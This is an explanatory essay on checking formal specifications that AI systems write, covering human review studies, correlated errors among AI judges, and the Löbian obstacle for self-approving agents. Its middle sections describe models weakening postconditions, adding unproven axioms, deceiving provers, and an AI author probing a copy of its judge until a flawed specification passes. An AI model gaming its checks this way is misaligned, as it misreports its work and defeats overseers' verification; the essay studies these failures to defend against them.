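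The opposite fault is a specification that nothing can satisfy. One exercise in the AuXSpec collection contained a condition of the form "for every position *i*, if *i* is less than *n*, then P holds exactly when Q holds". Lean parsed it as "(if *i* is less than *n*, then P holds) exactly when Q holds". For positions where *i* is not less than *n*, the part in brackets is automatically true, so Q had to hold for those positions too, and the specification rejected every output. The human reviewer had approved the line because it reads correctly. An attempted proof exposed the error, and checking that at least one output is acceptable would also expose it.

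Another method is to state something that ought to follow from the specification and ask a prover to derive it. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024), an earlier account of IronSpec, calls these derivations spec-testing proofs and compares them to the unit tests that programmers write for code. Our user might start with this consequence:

No deletion removes a file located in /home.

It follows from candidate B, because a location inside /work is not inside /home. It does not follow from candidate A, and the path with ".." is a counterexample. A single proof of this kind covers every possible path, which no list of examples can do. She might then try a stronger one:

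Every file that is in /home when the agent starts is still there when it stops.

This does not follow even from B, because the agent can move a file into /work and delete it there. The user did not have to think of that trick, only of what she wanted to keep, which is much easier for most people. However, each expected consequence is another formal statement that can contain its own mistakes, and the method does not test anything the user forgot to consider.

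The evidence for combining these methods is good. *IronSpec* applied automatic sanity checks, spec-testing proofs and mutation testing to 14 specifications, six of which came from real systems that experts had built and proved correct. It reports ten specification bugs, with at least one in each of the six real systems.

### Translation back into plain language

A model can also translate the formula back into English for the user. A careful translation of candidate A would be "the agent may delete a file only if the path, as written, begins with /work/". A user who knows about ".." might notice the problem. A looser translation, "the agent may delete only files in /work", would just repeat her instruction, and it would describe candidate B equally well. Translation can expose a wrong directory or a missing "not", but it easily loses a distinction that ordinary language doesn't make.

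One way to test a plain-language description of a program is to have another agent rebuild the program from it. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tried this on 72 programming tasks that developers at a company had completed by conversing with an AI assistant. A model described each result, and a second agent rebuilt the program from the description without having seen the code or the conversation. Tests and AI judges compared the two programs on a scale from 0 to 6. The average score was 5.06, and it rose to 5.74 after the model revised its descriptions.

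In one task, a program cleaned up old records, and the original code counted failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one. The developer's summary left this out. The program that the agent rebuilt from that summary met three of 12 conditions, while the one it rebuilt from the model's description met all 12. A person reading the summary might never have noticed the omission. If a second model received only the sentence "the agent may delete only files in /work", it might well write candidate B, and the mismatch would warn a user who had started from candidate A. But AfterVibe scores a description against the code it came from, so a description that accurately records a bug gets a high score.

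### Cases on which two candidates disagree

The user can judge a case where the candidates differ without having to read either formula, as with the two versions of "the same elements" in the sorting example. A solver would find "/work/../home/notes", and the user would be asked whether the agent may delete this file, which is her notes file in /home. If she answers no, candidate A is ruled out as too weak, because it allows the deletion. The solver might also find "/home/../work/old.log", which A forbids the agent to delete even though the file is in /work, so A is also too strong.

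*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) develops this into a full procedure for rules about the order of events. The user first labels a few sample runs as acceptable or unacceptable. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with those labels and picks one as its guess. It then finds a run on which the guess and a rival formula disagree and asks the user to label it. The user's answer eliminates every formula that gives the wrong verdict on that run. The program repeats this process until it can find no run on which the guess and a remaining rival disagree.

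One example is a robot that should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one stage, the program's guess required only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup, so the program showed the simulated user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver". The simulated user rejected it, and the correct formula became the new guess. The whole process took 16 labels with one plain-language hint, or 20 without it.

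After ten initial labels, the program needed an average of 6.2 more across 36 rules, though it sometimes had to choose among up to 5.1 million formulas. When it showed only runs that were possible in a given environment, it needed an average of 2.5 more. It identified every rule if it compared its guess with all the rival formulas. However, the user was a computer simulation that always labelled runs correctly, and the right formula was always among those the program searched.

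The second condition is more serious in practice. Candidates A and B both allow the agent to move a file into /work and delete it, so comparing them will never lead to a question about that case. Raising it would take a third candidate that forbids it.

### Lahiri's grand challenge

*Intent Formalization*, a March 2026 article by Lahiri of Microsoft Research, argues that translating what users want into checkable specifications should be a grand challenge for computer science. AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. The code usually looks right whether or not it is, and many developers accept it without reading it. Lahiri concludes that people must use the specification to state and check what they want.

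Lahiri does not expect everybody to write full formal specifications. The simplest option he describes is a handful of tests for ambiguous points in a request. Next come conditions that the program checks as it runs, then logical specifications that a verifier proves for every input, and finally special-purpose languages from which a tool generates the program. He regards validation as the main bottleneck at every level. Automatic tests can do part of it, and *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2024) had already proposed a way to test specifications that a computer cannot simply run. Its automatic scores exposed three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two more with copying errors. The user has to do the rest by answering questions, and Lahiri wants each question to yield as many correct specifications as possible.

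He builds on TiCoder, an interactive method that he and colleagues introduced in 2022. TiCoder has a language model write several programs for the same request, then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2, and have her accept or reject that output. A user who rejects it wants each shared element only once, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

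In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. The study was small, the exercises were short, and the developers judged programs rather than formal specifications. But the effect was large, and the study involved people, unlike Roy and Huang's experiments.

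Lahiri's list of open problems includes software with side effects, changes to existing code, and how to decide which questions are worth the user's time. TiCoder has to generate many complete programs to find a disagreement, which takes a lot of computation when the programs are large. An agent that deletes files acts through side effects, so the evidence from short functions is a better reason to continue his research programme than to rely on such methods for agents now.

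### Do people notice the errors?

Nearly all of these methods try to spare people from reading formal specifications, with good reason. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to check specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about behaviour over time. Each participant saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag, each with a starting position and a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They earned extra money for correct answers.

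On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to do slightly better. Participants also leaned toward the more dangerous error. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they called it valid more often than not, perhaps because they stopped looking after finding one winning plan.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but it did not measurably improve their accuracy. This is the best evidence against relying on translation back into plain language to check a specification.

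The result probably understates what trained reviewers can do, because the participants were new to the task and had to reason about every possible plan at once. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, although they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. Together with the TiCoder study, this suggests that people judge single cases more reliably than general rules.

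The results of the AuXSpec review are more favourable to experts. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared every part of 300 exercises with its description. The reviewer asked a fixed question about each part, such as whether the preconditions admitted exactly the inputs that the description allowed. An error counted only if the reviewer could give a test case that exposed it. The review and the proof attempts together found 14 faulty specifications, 12 of which the reviewer caught, but the number of faults that both missed is unknown.

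Wang, Yuan and colleagues then had two reviewers check 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that had passed the tests and AI judges. The reviewers confirmed 90, and they agreed on all 20 that they both read. The other ten each lacked a limit on the input, such as one guaranteeing that the answer would fit in 32 bits. Randomly chosen tests seldom reach the edge of the permitted range, so they had missed these errors.

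A specialist who knows the language, has a written description and is actively looking for a failing case can find most of the known faults in a short specification, but ordinary users who are asked to approve a finished one probably can't. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people to choose among several specifications, showing them example runs, and training them to look for broken rules, as auditors are trained. They did not test these remedies, but the first two closely resemble the questions that TiCoder asks.

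### Is a specification any easier to read than the program?

Reviewing a specification carefully may take as much work as reviewing the program, because a full specification can be as long as the program and just as hard to read. At the far end of Lahiri's range, this is almost true by definition. He describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents have turned the prose standards for 20 network data formats into a special-purpose language, from which a tool generates verified code. In Lahiri's words, "the specification *is* the program", so anyone who reviews one is reviewing a program, though in a more convenient notation.

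The usual reply is that a short property of a whole system can replace many detailed ones. In a booking system, the invariant "no two bookings for the same room overlap" covers the functions that add, move and import bookings, so none of them needs its own version of the rule. Lahiri thinks that one well-chosen invariant for a module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. The deletion rule has the same advantage, since it would still be one line long if the agent were ten times larger or chose what to delete in a different way.

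Paltenghi and Chandra found that their plain-language descriptions were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they described. That leaves a reviewer less to read, but the description of the clean-up program still had 34 requirements. They leave it to future work to determine whether people can review such descriptions well.

The reply works better for safety requirements than for complete correctness. An agent that never deletes anything satisfies candidate B, and so does one that empties every file in /work. Someone who only wants to protect the rest of the disk can accept both. A better short rule for her is that the agent's actions leave every file outside /work unchanged, which covers deleting, moving and overwriting. This rule is also stricter, since it forbids the agent from saving even a harmless settings file outside /work, and she would have to decide whether that is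 acceptable.

Short rules can still be hard to check. The specifications in the capture-the-flag study had only 17 to 49 symbols, yet people got most of them wrong, and length made no detectable difference to accuracy within that range. A short rule may also rely on long definitions. To work out where a path leads, a verifier needs a model of the file system that includes symbolic links, which are entries that point to other locations. If /work/shortcut points to /home, then deleting /work/shortcut/notes removes the user's notes without any ".." in the path. A person who approves candidate B is therefore also relying on someone's definition of "leads to". Reviewers can check that definition once and reuse it for every agent that runs on the same file system, much as number theorists rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

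## Is it circular for one AI to check another's specification?

Checking a specification properly takes a trained reader, and AI systems can write specifications much faster than trained readers can check them. Developers will be tempted to have a second AI do the checking. A common objection is that this is circular, since there is no reason to trust the second AI more than the first.

A check is circular if the mistake it should catch would also make the check pass. The circularity objection therefore applies more to some arrangements than to others.

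| Arrangement | Is it circular? |
|---|---|
| An AI writes a proof and a conventional program checks it | Not for the proof, but the program does not check whether the specification is faithful |
| One AI writes both the specification and the code | Yes, wherever one misunderstanding affects both |
| A second AI judges the specification | Only for errors that both AIs tend to make |
| Developers train an AI on the verdicts of an AI judge | Increasingly, because training favours the errors that the judge misses |

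### An AI proves and a program checks

A kernel applies fixed rules, so a flaw in an AI's reasoning gives no reason to expect a matching flaw in the kernel. A sound kernel rejects every invalid formal proof. AI judges are much less reliable at checking proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked models to assess other models' proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

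A proof checker therefore removes the circularity from checking the proof, but it does not check whether the specification is right. In the earlier example, a user lets an agent delete files only in /work. If an AI overlooks ".." and formalises her rule as candidate A, the checker will accept a valid proof that every deleted path begins with "/work/", but the agent can still delete /work/../home/notes.

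### One author for the code and the specification

If the same AI also writes the agent's code, the code may check only that each path begins with "/work/", which is all the specification requires. The proof is then almost immediate and doesn't use the missing fact about "..". Wang and colleagues saw something similar when models copied a faulty program's mistake into its specification.

If an AI works out the code and the specification separately, each from the user's request, a mistake in one may show up as a conflict with the other. *Verus-SpecGym* provides some evidence that an AI can get one wrong and the other right. It gives AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and asks them to write preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had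 specified incorrectly, and it solved 153 of them (82%). So a wrong program could have met a wrong specification on at most 34 of these problems. An agent that writes its code first and derives the specification from it would lose much of this protection.

When Paltenghi and Chandra tested plain-language descriptions of programs, they took their test conditions from sources such as the developer's conversation with the AI. They never took them from the description itself, because that "would make the validation circular".

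### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose an AI author gets 10% of its specifications wrong, and an AI judge misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the share of all specifications that are wrong but approved is

10% × 10% = 1%.

Now suppose that half of the author's errors are blind spots that the judge shares. For example, neither may think of "..". The judge misses all of these errors and 10% of the others, so the share becomes

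10% × (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%) = 5.5%.

The calculation assumes that each specification is either right or wrong, that a shared blind spot always hides the error, and that the remaining errors are independent. It leaves out the harm done by rejecting good specifications. In the second case, the judge misses 55% of this author's errors, but a developer who had tested it on other authors' mistakes might have measured a 10% miss rate and expected only 1% to slip through.

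Adding more judges does little if they all have the same blind spots:

| Judges who must all approve | Wrong but approved, independent errors | Wrong but approved, half of errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5.005% |

Leading models do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, using a benchmark with known preferences. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. By a standard approximation, *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much information as

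*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

If the two judges in the example above each err in 10% of cases and their errors have the same correlation of 0.56, both err in about 6% of cases (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9). The invented figure of 5.5% is therefore realistic, although nobody has measured this correlation for judges of specifications.

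Even unanimous agreement among AI models can mislead. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy should almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the sentences were ambiguous. Most of the models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among newer ones.

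### What AI judges of specifications miss

A Verus specification is written for a verifier and normally cannot be run. *Verus-SpecGym* extended a Verus feature that turns specifications into executable code, so that each one could be tested on concrete cases. These cases came from official contest tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break their rivals' programs.

The researchers then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 527 of its own specifications, giving it the problem statement and a few test cases with each one. Running the specifications had shown that 191 were wrong, and the model marked 49 of those, or 25.7%, as correct. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test.

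The judge was still useful, because wrong specifications made up 36% of the whole set but only 14% of those it approved. That is one in seven, however, and the true figure may be higher, as tests can miss errors too. Stronger models have appeared since, and shared blind spots are most likely when a model judges its own work.

Several of the errors would be easy to overlook. One problem asks for numbers to be arranged in pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6. Another problem asks for the four sticks that make the best rectangle by a given measure. The model wrote a formula for comparing rectangles but never used it, so its specification accepts any rectangle. A judge may treat the requirement as covered because the formula is there.

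In a third problem, some *n* − 1 of the *n* rectangles are guaranteed to have a point in common. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, both left this condition out of their specifications, which therefore accepted three rectangles that do not touch. If either model had judged the other's specification, it might well have approved it.

A judge's verdict also depends on what it compares the specification with. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected specifications, programs and proofs that five models had written for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results they could assess. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scored each specification from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.93 when the judge saw only the generated file and had to infer the intended behaviour from the code, and 0.78 when it saw a trusted reference specification instead. Inferring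 the intention from the code is close to circular, because a bug in the code looks like part of the intention.

Both averages seem high compared with the results of mechanical checks. Verus could prove only 46.8% of the accepted specifications equivalent to their references. This understates their quality, since a proof attempt can fail for a correct specification. But about 24% of the accepted results either failed a test case or contained a provably vacuous condition, which is firmer evidence of a fault. In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The specification fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to be in the collection. Given the lists [1], [2] and [3], it therefore accepts [9].

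Running specifications catches some of the errors that AI judges miss. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), seven faulty specifications passed an AI judge, and random testing caught two of them.

### When a model changes what it has to prove

The errors described so far have been accidents, but a model that must get a proof past a verifier can also make the task easier for itself. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. The model can weaken a postcondition, or narrow a precondition to exclude difficult inputs. It can also assume what it should prove, by adding an assumption, an axiom or an unproven lemma that the verifier accepts without proof.

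Researchers have seen such behaviour in several settings. Bursuc and colleagues found various cheating strategies in their vericoding experiments and added a script to detect attempts to bypass the proof checker, including by changing the goals. In *LiveFMBench* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues had models write specifications for C programs. Some outputs deceived the prover or ignored constraints in the code, and excluding these outputs lowered measured accuracy by about 20%. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a machine-made dataset had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which made the proofs trivial.

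*ExVerus* removed those tasks by asking a language model about each one five times, with slightly different prompts, and taking a majority vote. Five answers from one model are likely to share most of its blind spots. A verifier is a better check for this fault. Wang, Jiang and colleagues used one to try to prove that the postcondition holds for every possible output.

Detection is easiest when someone else wrote the specification. Ma and colleagues' software extracts the specification from the model's submission and requires it to match the original exactly. It also searches for instructions that make the verifier accept something without proof. For Lean, Comparator and the command that lists axioms perform similar checks. If the model wrote the specification itself, there is no original to match, so reviewers have to rely on vacuity checks, tests and comparison with the user's request.

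### Training on a judge's verdicts

Rewarding a model for successful proofs during training gives it a stronger incentive to change what it has to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore designed a reward that scores such changes below any legitimate proof. A complete, legitimate proof scores between 2 and 3, and a legitimate partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that passes verification only because the model altered the specification scores below 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores at most −2. Before the model starts, they also count the facts it must prove, so adding trivial ones doesn't raise its score. With this training, their models' success rate on unseen Dafny programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

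That training was not circular, because the reward came from a conventional verifier and a specification that the model could not change. If an AI judge had instead rewarded specifications the model wrote itself, training could have reinforced the errors that the model and judge share. In the earlier example, the AI author starts with errors in 10% of its specifications, and half of those errors come from blind spots it shares with the judge. Training penalises the other errors, which the judge usually catches, but rewards the shared ones as if they were correct.

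Suppose training removes every error outside the shared blind spots. The judge then approves every specification, so the measured error rate is zero, but 5% are still wrong. The result could be worse if training also rewards successful proofs, because weak specifications are easier to prove and training would push the model towards weak ones that the judge accepts. Ma and colleagues note the same danger for learned reward models in general, where training drifts towards outputs that score well without being correct.

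### An author that benefits from leniency

A judge will catch some of an honest author's mistakes and miss others. But an author that benefits from a lenient specification can look for one whose flaws the judge will miss. It might earn a higher reward for finishing proofs, or be free to do something that a faithful specification would forbid.

The difference affects how much confidence an approval justifies. Suppose a judge approves every faithful specification and 10% of the wrong ones. A faithful specification is ten times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. If nine in ten of an honest author's specifications are faithful, the odds that one is faithful are 9 to 1 before review and 90 to 1 after the judge approves it. If a second, independent judge with the same error rate also approves it, the odds rise to 900 to 1.

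An AI author trying to get a lenient specification approved can test many drafts on a copy of the judge before submitting one. Any wrong specification it submits will then nearly always pass. Since a wrong specification is now about as likely to be approved as a faithful one, approval is almost no evidence of faithfulness. Adding judges doesn't help if the author can predict them all. Even without a copy, an author that may resubmit after each rejection can keep trying until a wrong draft passes. If each new wrong draft has an independent 10% chance of approval, 22 drafts give it a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

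The judges may also have the same incentive as the author. If training rewarded both for completed proofs, both may tend to be lenient, and their agreement could reflect that shared incentive rather than two separate assessments of the specification.

Developers can make this kind of search harder by limiting resubmissions, keeping the rejected drafts, and using tests that the author never sees. They can also give more weight to a judge's objections than to its approvals, which give others nothing as specific to check. If a judge objects that a specification allows the agent to delete /work/../home/notes, anyone can check that claim without trusting the judge.

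### What each remedy leaves to trust

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers, and that more accurate models also shared more errors. Switching developers may now help less among the leading models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

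Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of only 0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But it raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models were wrong more often. Anyone who relies on a mixed panel must still trust that most of its members don't share an important blind spot. Developers can estimate that risk only on cases where they already know the right answer.

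Reference specifications written by human experts break the circle because they do not come from the models under test. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* first used such references to find the most reliable prover among six models, then evaluated specifications the models wrote themselves. But people still have to trust the references. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 taken from earlier benchmarks, and labelled 36 as probably defective. After one of these was repaired, ten of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it could be proved equivalent to it. References are also most useful on practice tasks, because anyone who had a trusted reference for a new system would not need an AI to write the specification.

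In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. For the deletion rule, one model might claim that the specification is faithful and the other might produce the path with "..". The judge only has to confirm that the specification accepts this path and that the path leads outside /work, which is much easier than finding the path. The user still has to trust that an opponent will find any serious fault and gain more by revealing it than by staying silent, and that the judge can tell a real objection from a merely persuasive one. Two copies of one model may both overlook "..", and then neither will point it out to the judge.

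In *prover-verifier training*, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, while the weaker model learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In some rounds, the stronger model is rewarded for making a wrong solution look right, which trains the weaker one to resist deception. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. People with limited time became better at checking solutions from the helpful version of the stronger model but worse at checking those from the deceptive version, so users would have to know which version they had. The method also needs problems with known answers, so someone must first collect correct and incorrect specifications, then trust that the training carries over to new ones.

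Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the AI that writes proofs only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a theorem prover as it adds to a library of formal facts. It would learn little about the outside world and could take no action there, which would limit any attempt to gain power. People would still have to trust the isolation and the selection of training material, and computer science includes a good deal about how to break into computers. The restrictions also apply to proof writing, where the AI's motives matter least because a proof checker already protects against a dishonest proof. A system that knows only mathematics and computer science cannot define harm to a patient or a dangerous DNA sequence, so another author has to write the safety specification.

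The same proposal includes a way to train the AI that translates mathematical statements into formal language. A translation counts as correct if the prover can prove it and it is useful for proving other statements, as the original was. The first condition alone would favour translations that are too easy to prove. The second rules out many of these, because a theorem whose assumptions can never hold is of no use in later proofs. The method works in mathematics because later results build on earlier ones and expose bad translations, but a new safety specification has no later results to test it.

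## Can a system prove that its own standard of proof is sound?

When one AI judges another's specification, the check fails wherever the two share an error. Logicians have identified a stricter form of this circularity that would remain even if neither system ever made a mistake. A formal *theory* is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is *sound* if all its theorems are true. An AI that acts on proofs has good reason to seek a proof that its own theory is sound, but two twentieth-century theorems show that no sufficiently strong, consistent theory can prove its own soundness. These theorems do not establish the much broader claim that AI can never verify AI.

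### Gödel's second theorem

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers, or ZFC, the set theory on which most of mathematics rests. Numbers can encode strings of symbols, and a proof is a string of symbols, so T can express statements about what T itself proves. Four pieces of notation are enough:

- T ⊢ P means that T proves P.
- □P is a formula in the language of T. It states that T proves P.
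- A → B means "if A, then B".
- ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. T can express its own consistency as □⊥ → ⊥, or "if T proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". Since no contradiction is true, this amounts to the claim that T proves none. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, holds that a consistent system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency:

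If T is consistent, then T does not prove □⊥ → ⊥.

Soundness implies consistency, so T cannot prove its own soundness either.

Logicians have built theories that prove their own consistency, but these theories are too weak to prove that any two numbers have a product. The form of the consistency proof may also matter. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and it can prove that any finite selection of them is consistent. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a proof about all numbers *compact* if its proofs of the separate cases all use axioms from one such finite selection, and argues that Gödel's theorem rules out compact proofs of consistency. On this view, another kind of consistency proof might still be possible. Such a proof would be of limited use to an AI that relies on its own standard in advance, because the AI needs a single general statement that it can use inside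 later proofs.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls a deceptively simple question: does a theory prove the sentence that states its own provability? Martin Löb answered it in 1955 with a more general theorem:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, T proves even the modest claim "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it also proves the conjecture.

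The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which hold for any formulas A and B:

- (a) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. T can confirm any finished proof.
- (b) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T can join two proofs together.
- (c) T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is fact (a), proved inside T.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then P." Gödel's methods provide such a sentence for any P, and T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. The argument then runs as follows:

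1. T ⊢ □P → P. This is the assumption.
2. T ⊢ L → (□L → P). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)), by fact (a).
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), by using fact (b) twice.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by fact (c).
6. T ⊢ □L → □P, from steps 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → P, from steps 6 and 1.
8. T ⊢ L, because L is equivalent to the formula in step 7.
9. T ⊢ □L, by fact (a).
10. T ⊢ P, from steps 7 and 9.

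The argument uses the assumption only at step 7. Without it, the argument stops at "if T proves L, then T proves P", which doesn't establish that T proves P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, so it also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Switching to another formal language would help only if the new one lacked something the proof needs. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to work out general conditions under which Gödel's theorems apply, so a computer has checked these limits on proof.

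### An agent that approves its successor

Löb's theorem became a topic in AI safety through work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Gödel's theorem created a problem for the most straightforward version of the model.

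The difficulty arises because an agent cannot predict everything a smarter successor will do. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could do this reliably for future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They name the problem after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee the behaviour of smarter agents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares two military systems. Existing verification methods could show that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would invent strategies nobody had listed.

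*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through the problem for a simple agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests improvements. It takes a suggested action *a* only if the component supplies a valid proof in T of φ(*a*), the statement that *a* has at least as much expected utility as the default. Expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

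Suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a new version that works in the same way but has a better source of suggestions. The natural argument for accepting goes like this:

1. The new version's code shows that it will either take the default action or take an action *a* for which it has a proof of φ(*a*).
2. If it takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If it takes *a*, then T proves φ(*a*), so φ(*a*) is true.
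4. Either way, the new version does at least as well as the default.

With the further assumption that the default is no worse after the replacement than before it, the replacement is acceptable. A person who trusts T will agree to step 3 without hesitation. But the agent has to carry out the argument inside T, where step 3 requires a general principle:

For every action *a*, □φ(*a*) → φ(*a*).

If T proved this principle, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove φ(*a*) for every action, including that wiping the user's disk is at least as good as doing nothing. A sound theory cannot prove that, so it cannot prove the principle, and the agent has to reject a replacement that its designers can see is harmless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle*. It is just as severe if the new version uses a stronger theory, because the stronger theory proves everything that T proves.

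*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes between permission for one particular action and general permission for a second agent to act. The first agent would have no trouble if it could wait for each proof and check it. But when it delegates, it has to affirm in advance every judgement the second agent might make, including those whose proofs do not exist yet.

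Designers could try giving the agent the missing principle as an axiom, but the resulting theory would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong with an example they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed eventually but does not care when or by whom. It can press the button now or leave everything as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is fine, so the button will be pressed either way. It therefore waits. Each later version is in the same position and waits too, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button at once, because it cannot prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. Any way round the Löbian obstacle therefore has to allow harmless replacements without allowing endless delay.

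### Partial ways round

The simplest remedy is a descending chain of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory consist of the one before it plus the principle that whatever the earlier theory proves is true. T₇ then proves that T₆ is sound, so an agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven replacements the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another by the same argument. Starting at a higher number would allow more replacements, but each successor would still have a weaker standard of proof than its parent. Every approval is an ordinary, checkable proof, but to show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume that a certain very large infinite set exists, which ZFC does not prove. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes reviews of a practical version that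 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built in the proof assistant HOL. This version also needs an assumption about large infinite sets.

Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove the next sound for statements of a limited form, so the replacements never have to stop. In statements of this form, a computer could check each case. "At every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by *t*" qualifies if the environment is computable. Such statements cover much of what a safety specification would contain. Even so, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an account of a MIRI workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory", although they handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

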